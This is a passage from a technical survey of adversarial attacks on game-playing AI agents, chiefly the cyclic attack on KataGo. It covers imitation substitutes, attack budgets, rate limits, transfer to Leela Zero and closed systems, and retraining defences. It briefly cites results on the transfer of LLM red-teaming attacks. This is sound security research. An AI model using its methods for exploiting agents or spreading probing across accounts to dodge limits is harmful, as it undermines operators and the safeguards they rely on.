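A predictor that starts from random weights would keep the attack black-box, but it would have to learn to predict Go moves from the victim's games alone. Wang and colleagues note that Bui and colleagues needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate robots, and expect Go to need more. If a game lasts 250 moves, the victim plays 125 of them, so even ten million examples would take 80,000 games. An attacker could probably reduce the number of games by starting with another public Go network, which already predicts sensible moves, and training it on the victim's games.

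A good learned model of the victim could have helped the passing adversary, which gained a great deal from exact simulation of a small search. It would probably have done little for the final cyclic adversary, which gained nothing from exact simulation in the same kind of test.

### Substitute policies in attacks on observations

The attacks in this subsection all alter what the victim observes, which an ordinary opponent can't do. They are still useful evidence about imitation because many depend on it. Huang and colleagues used substitute agents in their Atari attacks that had learned the games on their own, but an attacker can also train a substitute to copy the victim.

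Attacks with such copies go back at least to 2019. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the attacker trains the substitute on the victim's answers to queries. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), the attacker has a replica of the victim's environment and observes the victim's behaviour and rewards. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, used Bui and colleagues' technique to imitate whole teams. They call their setting strictly black-box, yet they let the attacker control a team member's actions during training.

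*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* measures how much less damage attacks do when they use a substitute for the victim. One victim averaged 356 points in the Atari game Breakout. A simple gradient attack cut this to 34 points using the victim's own gradients and to 118 using a substitute's. The paper's more elaborate attack cut it to 7 and 28. All nine attacks tested did less damage through a substitute, partly because they exploited quirks of the substitute that the victim didn't share. But the best attack through a substitute did more damage than the simple attack with full access, so the choice of method can matter more than access.

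Some attackers can build a substitute without querying the victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) trains one from existing recordings of safe behaviour. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-arm policies trained by imitation. Changes computed on one policy and applied to another cut task success by as much as 88%, 99% and 100% on three tasks.

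Andam and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a substitute. On 22 cooperative tasks, they compared a white-box attack and an imitation attack with two attacks that never see the victims' actions. One reads the agents' observations and alters them so that teammates perceive different situations. The other adds a fixed pattern of changes without reading anything. In 6 of 10 food-gathering tasks, at least one of these two attacks matched or beat the imitation attack. In two StarCraft scenarios, the attack that reads observations came close to the white-box attack. But the imitation attack had only 5,000 steps of data and might have done better with more.

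These results probably make imitation look easier than it is for an attacker who can only play against the victim. For an attack on the victim's observations, the imitation only has to be accurate enough to help find a harmful change to the current input. An opponent has to steer the victim into trouble over many moves, and small errors in the imitation at each move can add up and badly mislead the opponent.

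### How close imitation comes to gray-box access

With enough games, an attacker can use imitation to train a network that predicts what the victim will do in a given position, which the attacker could otherwise learn from the victim's own network. This suggests that black-box and gray-box access differ only in how many games and how much training the attacker needs. The argument at the start of this section supports that view for a frozen victim without memory, because an attacker with unlimited games can find the best response without inside knowledge. The football experiment is also consistent with it. Gray-box access saved a great deal of training, but the black-box adversaries eventually reached the level that the gray-box adversaries had reached after 5 million steps.

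An imitator is reliable only near positions in the recorded games, whereas a gray-box attacker can query the victim's network about any position. In the earlier example, the victim falls for a trap 99% of the time, and a gray-box attacker discovers this with one query. An imitator trained only on games in which the victim defends well will probably predict another good defence, so a search that relies on it will reject the trap. The attacker then has to play the trap by chance in a real game before the imitator can learn about it. Weaknesses that survive self-play tend to lie in unusual positions, where an imitator has the least data.

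Training the adversary against the imitator would require fewer games with the real victim, but the adversary may learn to exploit mistakes that only the imitator makes, as the Breakout attacks exploited quirks of the substitute. Bui and colleagues avoid this by continuing to train the adversary against the real victim, so their method still requires those games.

The experiments therefore support a limited version of the claim. Imitation gave a large advantage in one of four robot games, and nobody has shown that it can replace access to the network in Go. Keeping the weights private means an attack requires more play against the victim, which can make the attack infeasible if the operator also limits play. Such a limit also restricts outside testers. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may need access to a system's internals for this reason, since an auditor who can only query the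 system might run out of steps before finding a weakness that a more patient attacker would find.

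## Counting games, queries, compute and earlier checkpoints

The Go attackers had no limit on games or queries, but the researchers recorded how much they used. Which real attackers could afford the same depends on the unit, because an attacker has four different budgets:

- The game budget is the number of full games the attacker may play against the victim.
- The query budget is the number of times the attacker may evaluate the victim's network or ask it for an action.
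- Training compute is the processing it takes to play the training games and update the adversary. The unit here is the GPU-day, the work that one V100 graphics processor does in a day.
- Search during play is the number of positions the adversary examines before each move in a match.

An attack can use little of one resource and much of another. Wang and colleagues trained the original cyclic adversary with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo but under 2% as many games.

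| | Games | Share of KataGo's games | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's compute | GPU-seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing adversary | 91,800 | 0.16% | 20.4 | 0.13% | 19 |
| Original cyclic adversary | 1.01 million | 1.8% | 2,223 | 14% | 190 |
| 2022 KataGo network | 56.6 million | 100% | 15,881 | 100% | 24 |

The last column is compute divided by games. The passing adversary needed few games and little compute. Each of the cyclic adversary's training games took about eight times as much compute as one of KataGo's, which is why the cyclic adversary's percentages for games and compute differ so much.

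The compute figures are estimates. The cyclic adversary trained for about 933 GPU-days on a mix of newer GPUs, and Wang and colleagues converted this to V100 time by comparing how fast each type generated games. KataGo's total is meant as a minimum. An earlier stage of its training took 6,730 GPU-days according to the records, and they assumed that later training data took at least as much compute per example. If it took more, the adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's compute.

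The adversaries' totals also cover only the runs that produced the strongest versions. An attacker starting from nothing would also need resources for failed attempts, and some of the work isn't measured by any of these units. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that plays random legal moves around the edge of the board, and it won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 KataGo network without search. The program needed no training, but the researchers got the idea from watching their trained adversary.

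### What a training game costs

A rough count of network evaluations explains why some games cost so much more than others. Take one move by each side, and let $v$ be the victim's visits per move. The victim evaluates its own network about $v$ times. The adversary's 600 visits include about 300 evaluations of the victim's network and 300 of its own, which is about 48 times cheaper to run. Measured in evaluations of the victim's network, the cost of the two moves is

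$$C(v) \approx v + 300 + \frac{300}{48} \approx v + 306$$

| Victim's visits per move | Cost of two moves | Compared with no search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 307 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,330 | 4 times |
| 4,096 | 4,402 | 14 times |
| 131,072 | 131,378 | 428 times |

The count doesn't include savings from reusing evaluations of repeated positions. Nearly all the computation goes into the adversary's predictions when the victim doesn't search, but the victim's search accounts for more than 99% of it at 131,072 visits, the last setting in the cyclic adversary's training.

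The first games in that run took even less compute, because the earliest victim's network was as small as the adversary's. By the same count, a pair of moves in the last stage took more than 10,000 times as much compute as a pair in the first. KataGo's own training games never used that much compute per pair of moves. Its most thorough self-play searches used 1,500 visits a move, so two moves took at most about 3,000 evaluations.

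The passing adversary never played a victim that searched, so its compute rose in proportion to its training steps. When Tseng and colleagues attacked a retrained victim that did search, getting their adversary to work against four times as many search visits required slightly more than four times the compute, largely because the training games took more.

During a match, whether the cyclic adversary uses more computation per move than KataGo depends on how much KataGo searches. The adversary uses about 300 times as much as KataGo without search, but about 0.003% as much as KataGo with ten million visits. Tseng and colleagues' definition of training-compute robustness allows the adversary no more computation per move than the victim. By this count, an adversary with 600 visits meets this limit only if the victim uses about 300 visits or more.

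Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. More than 600 did not help and may have made it slightly worse, so an attacker has little reason to use more during play.

### The win-rate curve

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the cyclic adversary was doing at earlier points in its training. The victim here is the defended version of KataGo, which can't pass early, with 4,096 visits:

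| Training compute so far | Share of KataGo's compute | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 GPU-days | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 GPU-days | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 GPU-days | 14.0% | 95.7% |

The attack in the last row used 14% of KataGo's training compute, but the second row shows that about half as much is enough for a 94% win rate at this setting. The final 1,017 GPU-days raised the win rate by only 1.7 points, and that gain could be chance, since the curve uses about 50 games per checkpoint.

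Much of the extra compute went to games against victims with far more than 4,096 visits, and it probably helped the adversary win against KataGo with a million or ten million visits. A separate curve for each level of victim search would show how much compute the adversary needs to beat it.

The shape of the curve also depends on whether the horizontal axis counts training steps or compute. The strongest adversary had trained for 545 million steps. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from throughout training and found that the adversary was winning consistently against KataGo without search by about 220 million steps and relying mostly on the cyclic attack by about 270 million. It still struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million, so its success against them comes very late when plotted by training steps. But it was already winning 64.6% of games against KataGo at 4,096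 visits after a third of its total compute, so most of the compute must have gone into roughly the last tenth of the steps.

A curve can also show a difference between two victims with similar final results. Timbers and colleagues attacked two players of Leduc poker, a small game in which exact exploitability is known. One player always folded, and the other was produced by seven iterations of CFR+, an algorithm that approaches perfect play as it runs. Their exploitabilities were almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the attack took longer to learn against the second. An attacker with a small budget might beat only the player that always folds.

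Single measurements can also mislead in work on image classifiers, where tests usually report accuracy at one permitted size of change to the image. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that two models' accuracy curves can cross as that size grows, so the choice of size can decide which model looks more robust. When they varied the size on one standard set of images, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking.

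Scionis and colleagues also fix a query budget and check how close each set of attacks comes to the worst result their whole pool can find. Under one measure of image change, their attacks matched or beat a standard test on 8 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries, and on all 13 with 12,000. A victim's apparent robustness can therefore depend on how many queries the tester allows.

Their query counts do not carry over to game-playing agents. Those counts include every forward pass through the network and every backward pass, which calculates gradients and so requires white-box access. The KataGo attackers made only forward passes. A "query" to a Go agent might also mean a complete search that evaluates the network thousands of times. Researchers who set a query budget for an agent therefore have to specify what one query returns.

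### A million games at server speed

For an attacker with a private copy of KataGo, a million games are mainly a matter of processing time. Someone who has to play them on a public server faces a very different problem. The cyclic adversary's bot on the KGS Go server took a month to play its 2,300 or so games against the public. At that pace, the 1.01 million games in its training would take

$$\frac{1{,}010{,}000}{2{,}300} \approx 439 \text{ months} \approx 37 \text{ years}$$

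The passing adversary's 91,800 games would take a little over three years. Few operators would leave a program unchanged for that long.

These figures describe one bot and one training method. An attacker who could play many games in parallel would finish sooner, and the researchers had no reason to limit the number of games. The adversary trained on boards of many sizes, and 11% of its games were on boards smaller than 12 by 12, where it fails to set up the ring or win. An attacker who could play only a few games would leave these out. Nobody knows how much such changes could reduce the total, but the reduction would have to be enormous to make the attack practical at the pace of one server account.

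The number of games also understates how much information the attacker gets. One game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail lasted 298 moves, so each side played about 149. At each of its turns, the adversary evaluates the victim's network about 300 times in its search. The total for one game is

$$149 \times 300 = 44{,}700$$

A black-box player in the same game would see 149 victim moves. The ratio of 300 network evaluations to one observed move doesn't depend on game length, because the victim makes one real reply to each adversary move. At this game length, a month of play on the server would reveal about 343,000 victim moves, and the adversary's search evaluates the victim's network that many times in fewer than eight games.

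Some training games used smaller boards, so the average board had about 74% as many points as a full-sized one. If games are shorter in the same proportion, the adversary's search made about 33 billion evaluations of victims' networks over the whole training run, and the victims played about 110 million moves.

An evaluation returns the probability of every possible move and can be run on positions that never arise in the game. An observed move shows only one choice, but it includes the effect of the victim's search. An evaluation is therefore much more useful for learning how the bare network reacts to an unusual position, though an observed move may be better for learning how a deployed victim with a lot of search reacts.

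### Earlier checkpoints and adjustable search

The million games did not all have the same opponent. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary with a curriculum, a sequence of victims that starts weak and gets stronger. It had 28 stages:

| Stages | Victim | Victim's visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Ten earlier KataGo checkpoints, from weak to strong | 1 (no search) |
| 11 | The 2022 KataGo network | 1 (no search) |
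| 12–28 | The 2022 KataGo network | 2, rising in steps to 131,072 |

All these victims had the defence against passing early. The adversary moved to the next stage after winning more than half its games, or more than 75% once the victim had at least two visits. The researchers could set up these stages because KataGo's developers publish its training history and anyone who runs the program can set its number of visits.

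Gray-box access does not by itself let an attacker query earlier checkpoints or change how much search the victim uses. A company might let customers query its current network without releasing older ones, or might fix the amount of search. An attacker would then have to start training against the strong victim.

An attacker that starts against a strong victim has trouble learning, because it learns by comparing good and bad results. If it loses every game, the results do not show which moves came closest to working. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for their curriculum, since an adversary with random initial weights almost always loses to a highly capable victim.

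Training against weaker victims first gives an adversary some wins to learn from at every stage. Suppose an untrained adversary would beat the final victim once in a billion games, so that its first win would take about a billion games on average. Now suppose it trains against 27 weaker victims before the final one. The first is weak enough to lose to an untrained adversary fairly often, and an adversary that has mastered one victim wins 2% of its games against the next. The first win against each new victim then takes about 50 games on average, or about 1,350 games over the 27 steps. The adversary needs many more games to master each victim.

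Training in the Go attacks had to start against a victim that a beginner could beat. The passing adversary started against a KataGo checkpoint that loses every game to random legal moves, so it could easily find wins. Once the defence blocked this way of winning, the same checkpoint lost only occasionally, and only to a program that mirrored its moves. This may be why the cyclic adversary's curriculum started with a much earlier and smaller network.

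There is good evidence that attackers benefit from being able to increase the victim's search gradually, because the Go attack by Timbers and colleagues improved greatly when they raised the victim's simulations in stages. But every victim in that sequence used the same kind of network at full strength, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether older checkpoints help. Wang and colleagues do not compare runs with and without older checkpoints.

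The older checkpoints may have served mainly to teach the adversary basic skills. The attack it learned early in training against the weakest checkpoint did not work well on later ones, and by the end, its attack on the 2022 network no longer worked well on the weakest. The expert who reviewed the games found no consistent strategy in the early wins. If the first stages taught general skills such as how to capture stones, an attacker without the early checkpoints might be able to use other weak Go programs instead. The later stages would be harder to replace, because in them the adversary practised against the target network itself.

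Tseng and colleagues give a partial example of an attack with gaps in the sequence of checkpoints. They attacked the final version of a KataGo network that they had retrained nine times, without using any of the eight versions in between. The adversary still learned to win most games at 512 visits. However, its initial weights came from an early version of the original cyclic adversary, which had trained against public KataGo checkpoints, and the researchers include the 164 GPU-days used to produce those weights in the adversary's total compute. An attacker can apparently do without a victim's most recent predecessors if an older related network is public.

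### Which budget runs out first

An attacker with their own copy of an open-source system is limited mainly by compute. They can play as many games and make as many queries as their hardware allows, they may be able to download older checkpoints, and nobody else can see their failed attempts. The cyclic adversary's 2,223 GPU-days would take six years on one V100 or about three weeks on a hundred. The version that won 94% of games would take 12 days on a hundred V100s. The passing adversary needs about three weeks on one V100, so a hobbyist could train it.

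If a paid service accepts any Go position and returns a move, but not the probabilities behind it, a customer attacking it could estimate those probabilities by counting repeated answers, provided the victim's choices vary. At 100 requests per position, the 300 predictions for a single adversary move would take 30,000 requests, and a game of 149 adversary moves would take about 4.5 million. If the service showed the probability of each move, the same game would need only 44,700 requests. Showing probabilities to help ordinary users analyse their games could therefore reduce the requests needed for this attack by a factor of about 100.

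The customer has one advantage over the owner of a copy, which is that the service runs the victim's search. In a training game against a victim with 131,072 visits, the adversary accounts for only about 0.2% of the computation. A customer who paid a low flat price per move would avoid most of the compute that made the cyclic attack expensive. Whether the attack was practical would then depend on the number of requests and the price of each.

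A player on a public server usually has the fewest options, facing each opponent's current network at a fixed strength, one game at a time. Wang and colleagues note that people on KGS can still play the same unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust, so in a sense they are already running adversarial attacks. People can also learn from far fewer games than a neural network can. But a person who doesn't know what to look for may never try the right kind of position, and players had not exploited the cyclic weakness before the researchers' attack.

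In the robot attacks, Gleave and colleagues trained for less than 3% as many time steps as their victims had, which took only hours on an ordinary processor. Compute would hardly restrict an attacker who had the simulator. For an attacker who had to use a physical robot, the number of games would become a limit long before compute did, since every fall takes real time and may break something.

### Rate limits and repeated probing

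An operator can't reduce the compute an attacker owns, but can restrict games and queries. Let $r$ be the number of games each account may play per day, $k$ the number of accounts the attacker controls, and $T$ the number of days before the operator next changes the victim. The attacker's game budget against one frozen version is

$$N = k\,r\,T$$

If each account is limited to 20 games a day and the victim changes every 90 days, an account can play 1,800 games against each victim. Playing 1.01 million games would then take about 561 accounts, while the passing adversary's 91,800 would take 51. The limit could therefore stop an attack that needs 1.01 million games but only inconvenience one that needs 91,800. It would work much better if accounts were hard to create, for example because each required a payment or proof of identity.

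These numbers are reliable only for comparing known attacks. No experiment has established the smallest number of games from which anyone could learn an attack, which is the figure the operator wants. A limit just below one million games would protect only against this training method.

A limit on network queries can separate attackers from ordinary users more clearly. Someone studying a game might query a few hundred positions in a day, while the adversary's search queries that many for one move. A limit of 10,000 queries a day would not affect the person studying, but the adversary could make only about 33 moves a day, so a 298-move game would take four or five days. The attacker could still play without these predictions and try to learn from the results alone, but this would use more of the game budget.

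Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that probing an agent may be unrealistic for an adversary with limited access, and that developers might then reasonably give more weight to the agent's results against ordinary opponents. This argument is sensible for a closed system with no closely related public systems and a strict limit on play. It is much weaker for a service built on open-source software, because the attacker can do all the probing on a private copy and use the service only for the final games.

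Operators could also look for signs of probing. Tseng and colleagues suggest stateful defences, which track earlier interactions and can change the victim while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. They did not test one, so its effect on attacks like these is unknown.

Some features of the Go attacks would make them hard to distinguish from normal use. Early in training, the adversary loses nearly every game, as any beginner does against KataGo. It queries KataGo on positions a few moves ahead of the current one, as a person analysing a game would. A sudden increase in traffic from one account would be easier to notice, but an attacker could spread it over many accounts.

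The operator's clearest warning would be the attacker's first wins. A superhuman program should essentially never lose to an opponent who otherwise plays like a novice, as the cyclic adversary does, so even one such loss would be worth investigating. The operator might still have time to respond before the attack became reliable if the attacker was training on the service. But if the attacker had trained on a private copy, the first loss the operator saw could come from an adversary that already won most of its games.

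## Attacks trained on one system and used against another

An operator can keep a network private and limit how often anyone plays against it, but an attacker may still be able to train an adversary on a similar system. Zero-shot transfer means using an adversary against a system it has never trained against. The attacker's game and query budgets for the target are zero until the match begins, but they have full access to the system they trained on, which may be an open-source program on their own hardware.

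The target can differ from the training system in its weights, its architecture and how much it searches. The original cyclic adversary had a further mismatch when it played programs other than KataGo, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Giving it the target's network would have corrected the predictions, but the attacker would have needed gray-box access to the target during the match.

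### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues tested the original cyclic adversary, which beats the 2022 KataGo network in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, on two other open-source programs of the AlphaZero type:

| Target | Target's search per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | About 3% to 12% |
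| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | About 1% to 8% |

The intervals overlap so much that the results don't show which program is easier to beat. At these settings, both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate is superhuman.

Win rates this far below half give no useful bound on exploitability, but they are remarkable for a player of novice strength. On the Elo rating scale, a player who wins 3.5% of games against an opponent is about 576 points weaker:

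$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035} \approx 576$$

The world's top human player was rated about 3,845 at the time. Someone who won 3.5% of games against that player would be rated about 3,270, which would place them between 100th and 300th in the world. The adversary won these games by capturing ring-shaped groups, as it does against KataGo. It can't have won them through general skill, because it loses to amateurs.

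The low win rates are weak evidence about how robust Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are, because the adversary constantly faced replies it hadn't predicted and had never practised luring either program into forming a ring. Training the same kind of adversary against these programs would show how much of the gap from 97% is due to the lack of practice, but nobody has reported doing this.

### A Go agent built on a transformer

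KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu suspects that this explains the weakness. To judge whether a group is safe, the network may pass a count of its liberties from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the count can travel around it and include the same liberties several times, so the network judges the group to be much safer than it is.

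A transformer might avoid this mistake because each of its layers can directly relate any part of the board to any other. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer-based Go agent. They kept KataGo's input features, output layers and general training method, but the agent learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the weakness by imitating KataGo. They estimate that the agent is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits and superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

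The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against this agent, won 2.5% of its games when the agent used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the agent, and the new version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The agent searched 128 times as much in the second test, and more search normally makes the cyclic attack harder, so the gain at equal settings was probably larger than these figures suggest.

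The researchers had gray-box access to the agent throughout the fine-tuning, so the 78% is not a transfer result. It shows that an agent can lose only 2.5% of games to a transferred attack and still have a severe weakness. Fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the agent. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times as much compute as training the agent.

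Tseng and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned adversary had learned something peculiar to transformers. A small convolutional network they had trained as a control was also highly vulnerable to this adversary. In another test, they built a ring position that Black was winning on an 11 by 11 board. At 512 visits, the transformer-based agent gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

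### Transfer between KataGo networks

An attack can transfer poorly even between two checkpoints of the same program. By the end of its training, the passing adversary still beat the 2022 KataGo network almost every time, but its win rate had fallen to around 22% against a weaker checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training.

Wang and colleagues then trained one adversary against each of these two networks and tested both adversaries on both networks. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained on, at every level of victim search tested. If the adversaries had been winning through general skill, both would have done better against the weaker checkpoint. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have unique vulnerabilities.

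Fine-tuning an adversary against a new target can also make it worse against its original one. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the cyclic adversary against a KataGo network from May 2023, its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%. The fine-tuned version won about 13% of games against a third KataGo network, which had a different architecture and which it had not trained against.

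An attack may fail to transfer because the new target evaluates the trap correctly or because it never enters the trap. The cyclic adversary's finished attack transferred well to the quarter-way checkpoint but poorly to the earliest one in its curriculum. The Go expert who reviewed the games did not think the earliest checkpoint recognized the danger. It played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

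The "gift" attack, which Tseng and colleagues found in KataGo's December 2023 network, gets the network to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rules then prevent it from recapturing. The adversary won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer-based agent, even at only 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the adversary's games. The networks apparently share the flaw, but the adversary has learned to exploit it in only one of them.

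Transfer can also work much better in one direction than the other. The last adversary from Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence won 66% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits, and 36% at 4,096. A cyclic adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% of games against the victim from those nine rounds. Testing only one of these pairings would have given a misleading idea of how much the two networks have in common.

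### People using the cyclic attack

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned the cyclic attack by studying records of the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. The attack starts with a small group of stones that the program is likely to surround. Once the program's surrounding stones form a ring, the attacker surrounds the ring and must make its capture certain before the program starts defending it. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

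Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that had no connection to the researchers and was the strongest bot available on the KGS server at the time. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

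Other players have repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues report human wins against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, as well as KataGo. Pelrine also beat the transformer-based agent when it played at 65,536 visits.

Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games can't be compared directly with the adversary's 8 in 132, because his opponent, JBXKata005, is a version of KataGo, which the adversary also beats almost every time. Leela Zero is a fairer basis for comparison. Pelrine beat it when it used at least 2.5 times as much search as it had against the adversary, but Wang and colleagues give no win rate for those games. People seem to transfer the attack better than the trained policy does, but nobody has measured by how much.

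Several explanations are plausible:

- A person can learn the general idea of the ring, while the adversary may have learned particular shapes and sequences that work on KataGo.
- Pelrine is a strong player who can handle the rest of the board and recover from an unexpected reply, whereas the adversary plays like a novice.
- The adversary's search predicts KataGo's moves, while a person can watch what the actual opponent does.
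- A person can change their approach after a loss, while the adversary's weights stay fixed.

The published games aren't enough to separate these explanations, because Pelrine had all four advantages at once. Running the adversary against Leela Zero, with Leela Zero's own network in the adversary's search, would isolate the effect of bad predictions. Teaching the attack to weak players would show how much skill it needs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Pelrine is an expert, so these results are little evidence of whether ordinary amateurs could do so.

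Pelrine's attempts to copy later attacks support the idea that a person transfers a general plan. Tseng and colleagues had trained one adversary to form unusually large rings. Pelrine copied its attack on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits, against a KataGo network other than the one the adversary had trained on. Another cyclic attack, which depended on a very specific arrangement of stones, took Pelrine more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

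Pelrine's gift attack worked only against a victim with 1 visit and failed at 256 and 512 visits. The victim has to search the local position enough to offer the gift but not enough to see the consequences. The trained adversary can probably strike this balance more precisely than a person can, because it can query the victim's network. This suggests that an attacker without such access can more easily use a strategy with a wide margin for error than one that needs exact control of the victim's search.

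### From an open copy to a closed system

Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. If so, a private network and a strict limit on games would give much less protection than the size of the adversary's training run implies. The argument needs three premises:

1. The closed system shares a weakness with an open system.
2. An attacker can find a strategy that exploits this weakness by training on the open system.
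3. The strategy works on the closed system without access to its network.

The cyclic attack in Go is good evidence of a shared weakness, because it works on several independently trained programs, including the closed-source FineArt. Tseng and colleagues also list the closed program Golaxy as vulnerable. They think closed Go programs probably follow the same design principles as open ones, which would explain why both fail in the same way.

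How far the weakness extends depends on its cause. Tseng and colleagues conclude from the transformer experiment that convolutional networks are not the cause, which leaves self-play training or deep learning more generally. The experiment shows that an agent can have the weakness without a convolutional network. But convolution may still make it worse, since the convolutional control network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. If self-play is the cause, a closed system trained another way might not have the weakness.

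The case of the 2022 KataGo network also supports the premise that an attacker can find a strategy on an open system. Only one group had to do the search, and later attackers could learn the method from published games. However, an attacker can't tell in advance which strategies will transfer. An attacker who had found only the gift attack would have had nothing to use against the 2022 network or the transformer.

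There is strong evidence that people can use a strategy successfully without access to the target's network, but much weaker evidence that trained adversaries can. The adversary's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero would give it about a 71% chance of winning at least one of 20 independent games. One win might embarrass the program's owner, but the win rate is too low for the adversary to win a match.

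An attacker who has some access to the closed system can take an adversary trained against another system and train it further. An adversary that already wins 2.5% of its games has some wins to learn from almost immediately. Tseng and colleagues started from the original cyclic adversary for this reason, after seeing that it could beat the transformer-based agent when the agent used little search. They did not train another adversary from random weights for comparison, so it is unknown how much training this saved.

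### How far the Go results generalise

Go is unusually favourable for transferring attacks. Every program uses the same board and rules, so a ring of stones is the same situation in each program's game, and most strong programs use similar training methods. Two trading systems or two robots, by contrast, may differ in their observations, available actions and objectives.

*Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) shows how much a common representation can matter when agents trained to break into one simulated computer network are moved to another simulation. Between two similar simulations, the agents succeeded in 13.5% of attempts without adjustment, and in 47.4% after the researchers matched the two descriptions of the network by hand. Between two very different simulations, the agents never succeeded with hand matching alone, but they succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts after the researchers added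 a learned translation between the descriptions. These agents attack networks rather than other trained agents, so the comparison with Go is loose.

Attacks that alter what a victim observes can transfer well when the task stays the same. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacks built from recordings of a different controller on the same task caused about as many safety violations as attacks built from recordings of the target (median ratio 1.03 over 11 pairs of controllers). The paper does not test transfer to another task or to a robot that moves differently.

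How well an attack transfers also depends on the system it was trained on. *ARB4WM* (2026) computes changes to observations on one agent and applies them to others from the same family, all of which learn a predictive model of their environment. On a simple reaching task, changes computed on one agent left the others about 76% short of the maximum score on average, while changes computed on a different agent left the others about 55% short. Results for language models vary in a similar way. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that learned attacks kept 86% to 98% of their success on a new model, while *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) finds that transfer depends heavily on which model the attacker trained against.

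There is much less evidence on transfer for trained opponents outside Go, which can influence a victim only through legal actions. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party* leaves to future work whether its bystander adversaries can beat victims trained with a different algorithm, even on the same task.

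## Victims retrained between attacks

Once an attack on a trained agent is public, the agent's owner can retrain the agent against that attack, freeze the new version and test it again. The retrained victim usually looks safe when tested against the adversary it has just trained against, but it usually starts losing again if the attacker then trains a new adversary against it.

A fixed attack is one the attacker trained before the defence existed and has not changed since. An adaptive attack is one the attacker trained or tuned against the defended victim after the defence was final.

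Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Suppose a victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, so an attacker who always plays paper earns 0.25 a round. The victim's owner retrains it against that attack, and it now plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. Always playing paper now loses 0.25 a round, so the victim appears completely fixed in a test that repeats only that attack. But an attacker who switches to rock earns 0.25 a round, so the victim is as exploitable as before.

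The old adversary's result, like any single adversary's, is only a lower bound on what the best adversary could achieve. Retraining lowers that bound directly, because it rewards the victim for beating the old adversary, but the best adversary's result does not necessarily fall with it. An adaptive attack also gives only a lower bound, but the victim's owner has not had a chance to train against it.

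### The retrained robots

Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner from You Shall Not Pass in two ways, with the same procedure they had used to train adversaries. One runner practised only against the adversary. The other faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, picked at random at the start of each game.

Both defences worked against the known attack, reducing the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But the runner that had practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner with mixed practice did better, but it still lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, compared with 48% for the original runner. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may rely on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy for an adversary to manipulate.

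The researchers then repeated the attack against each retrained runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. With the fixed test alone, retraining would have appeared to cut the attacker's success by nearly nine-tenths.

The new adversaries win by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence protects against attacks that merely confuse the victim, and they think more retraining is promising. Tripping is a fairly sensible way to block a runner, so the new win rates may be weaker evidence of faulty judgement than the old one was, although the runner still loses to an opponent that never stands up.

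### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers began retraining it against the cyclic attack in mid-December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with the attack already under way. Online players then found other kinds of cyclic positions, and the developers added these until the share reached a few tenths of a percent. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

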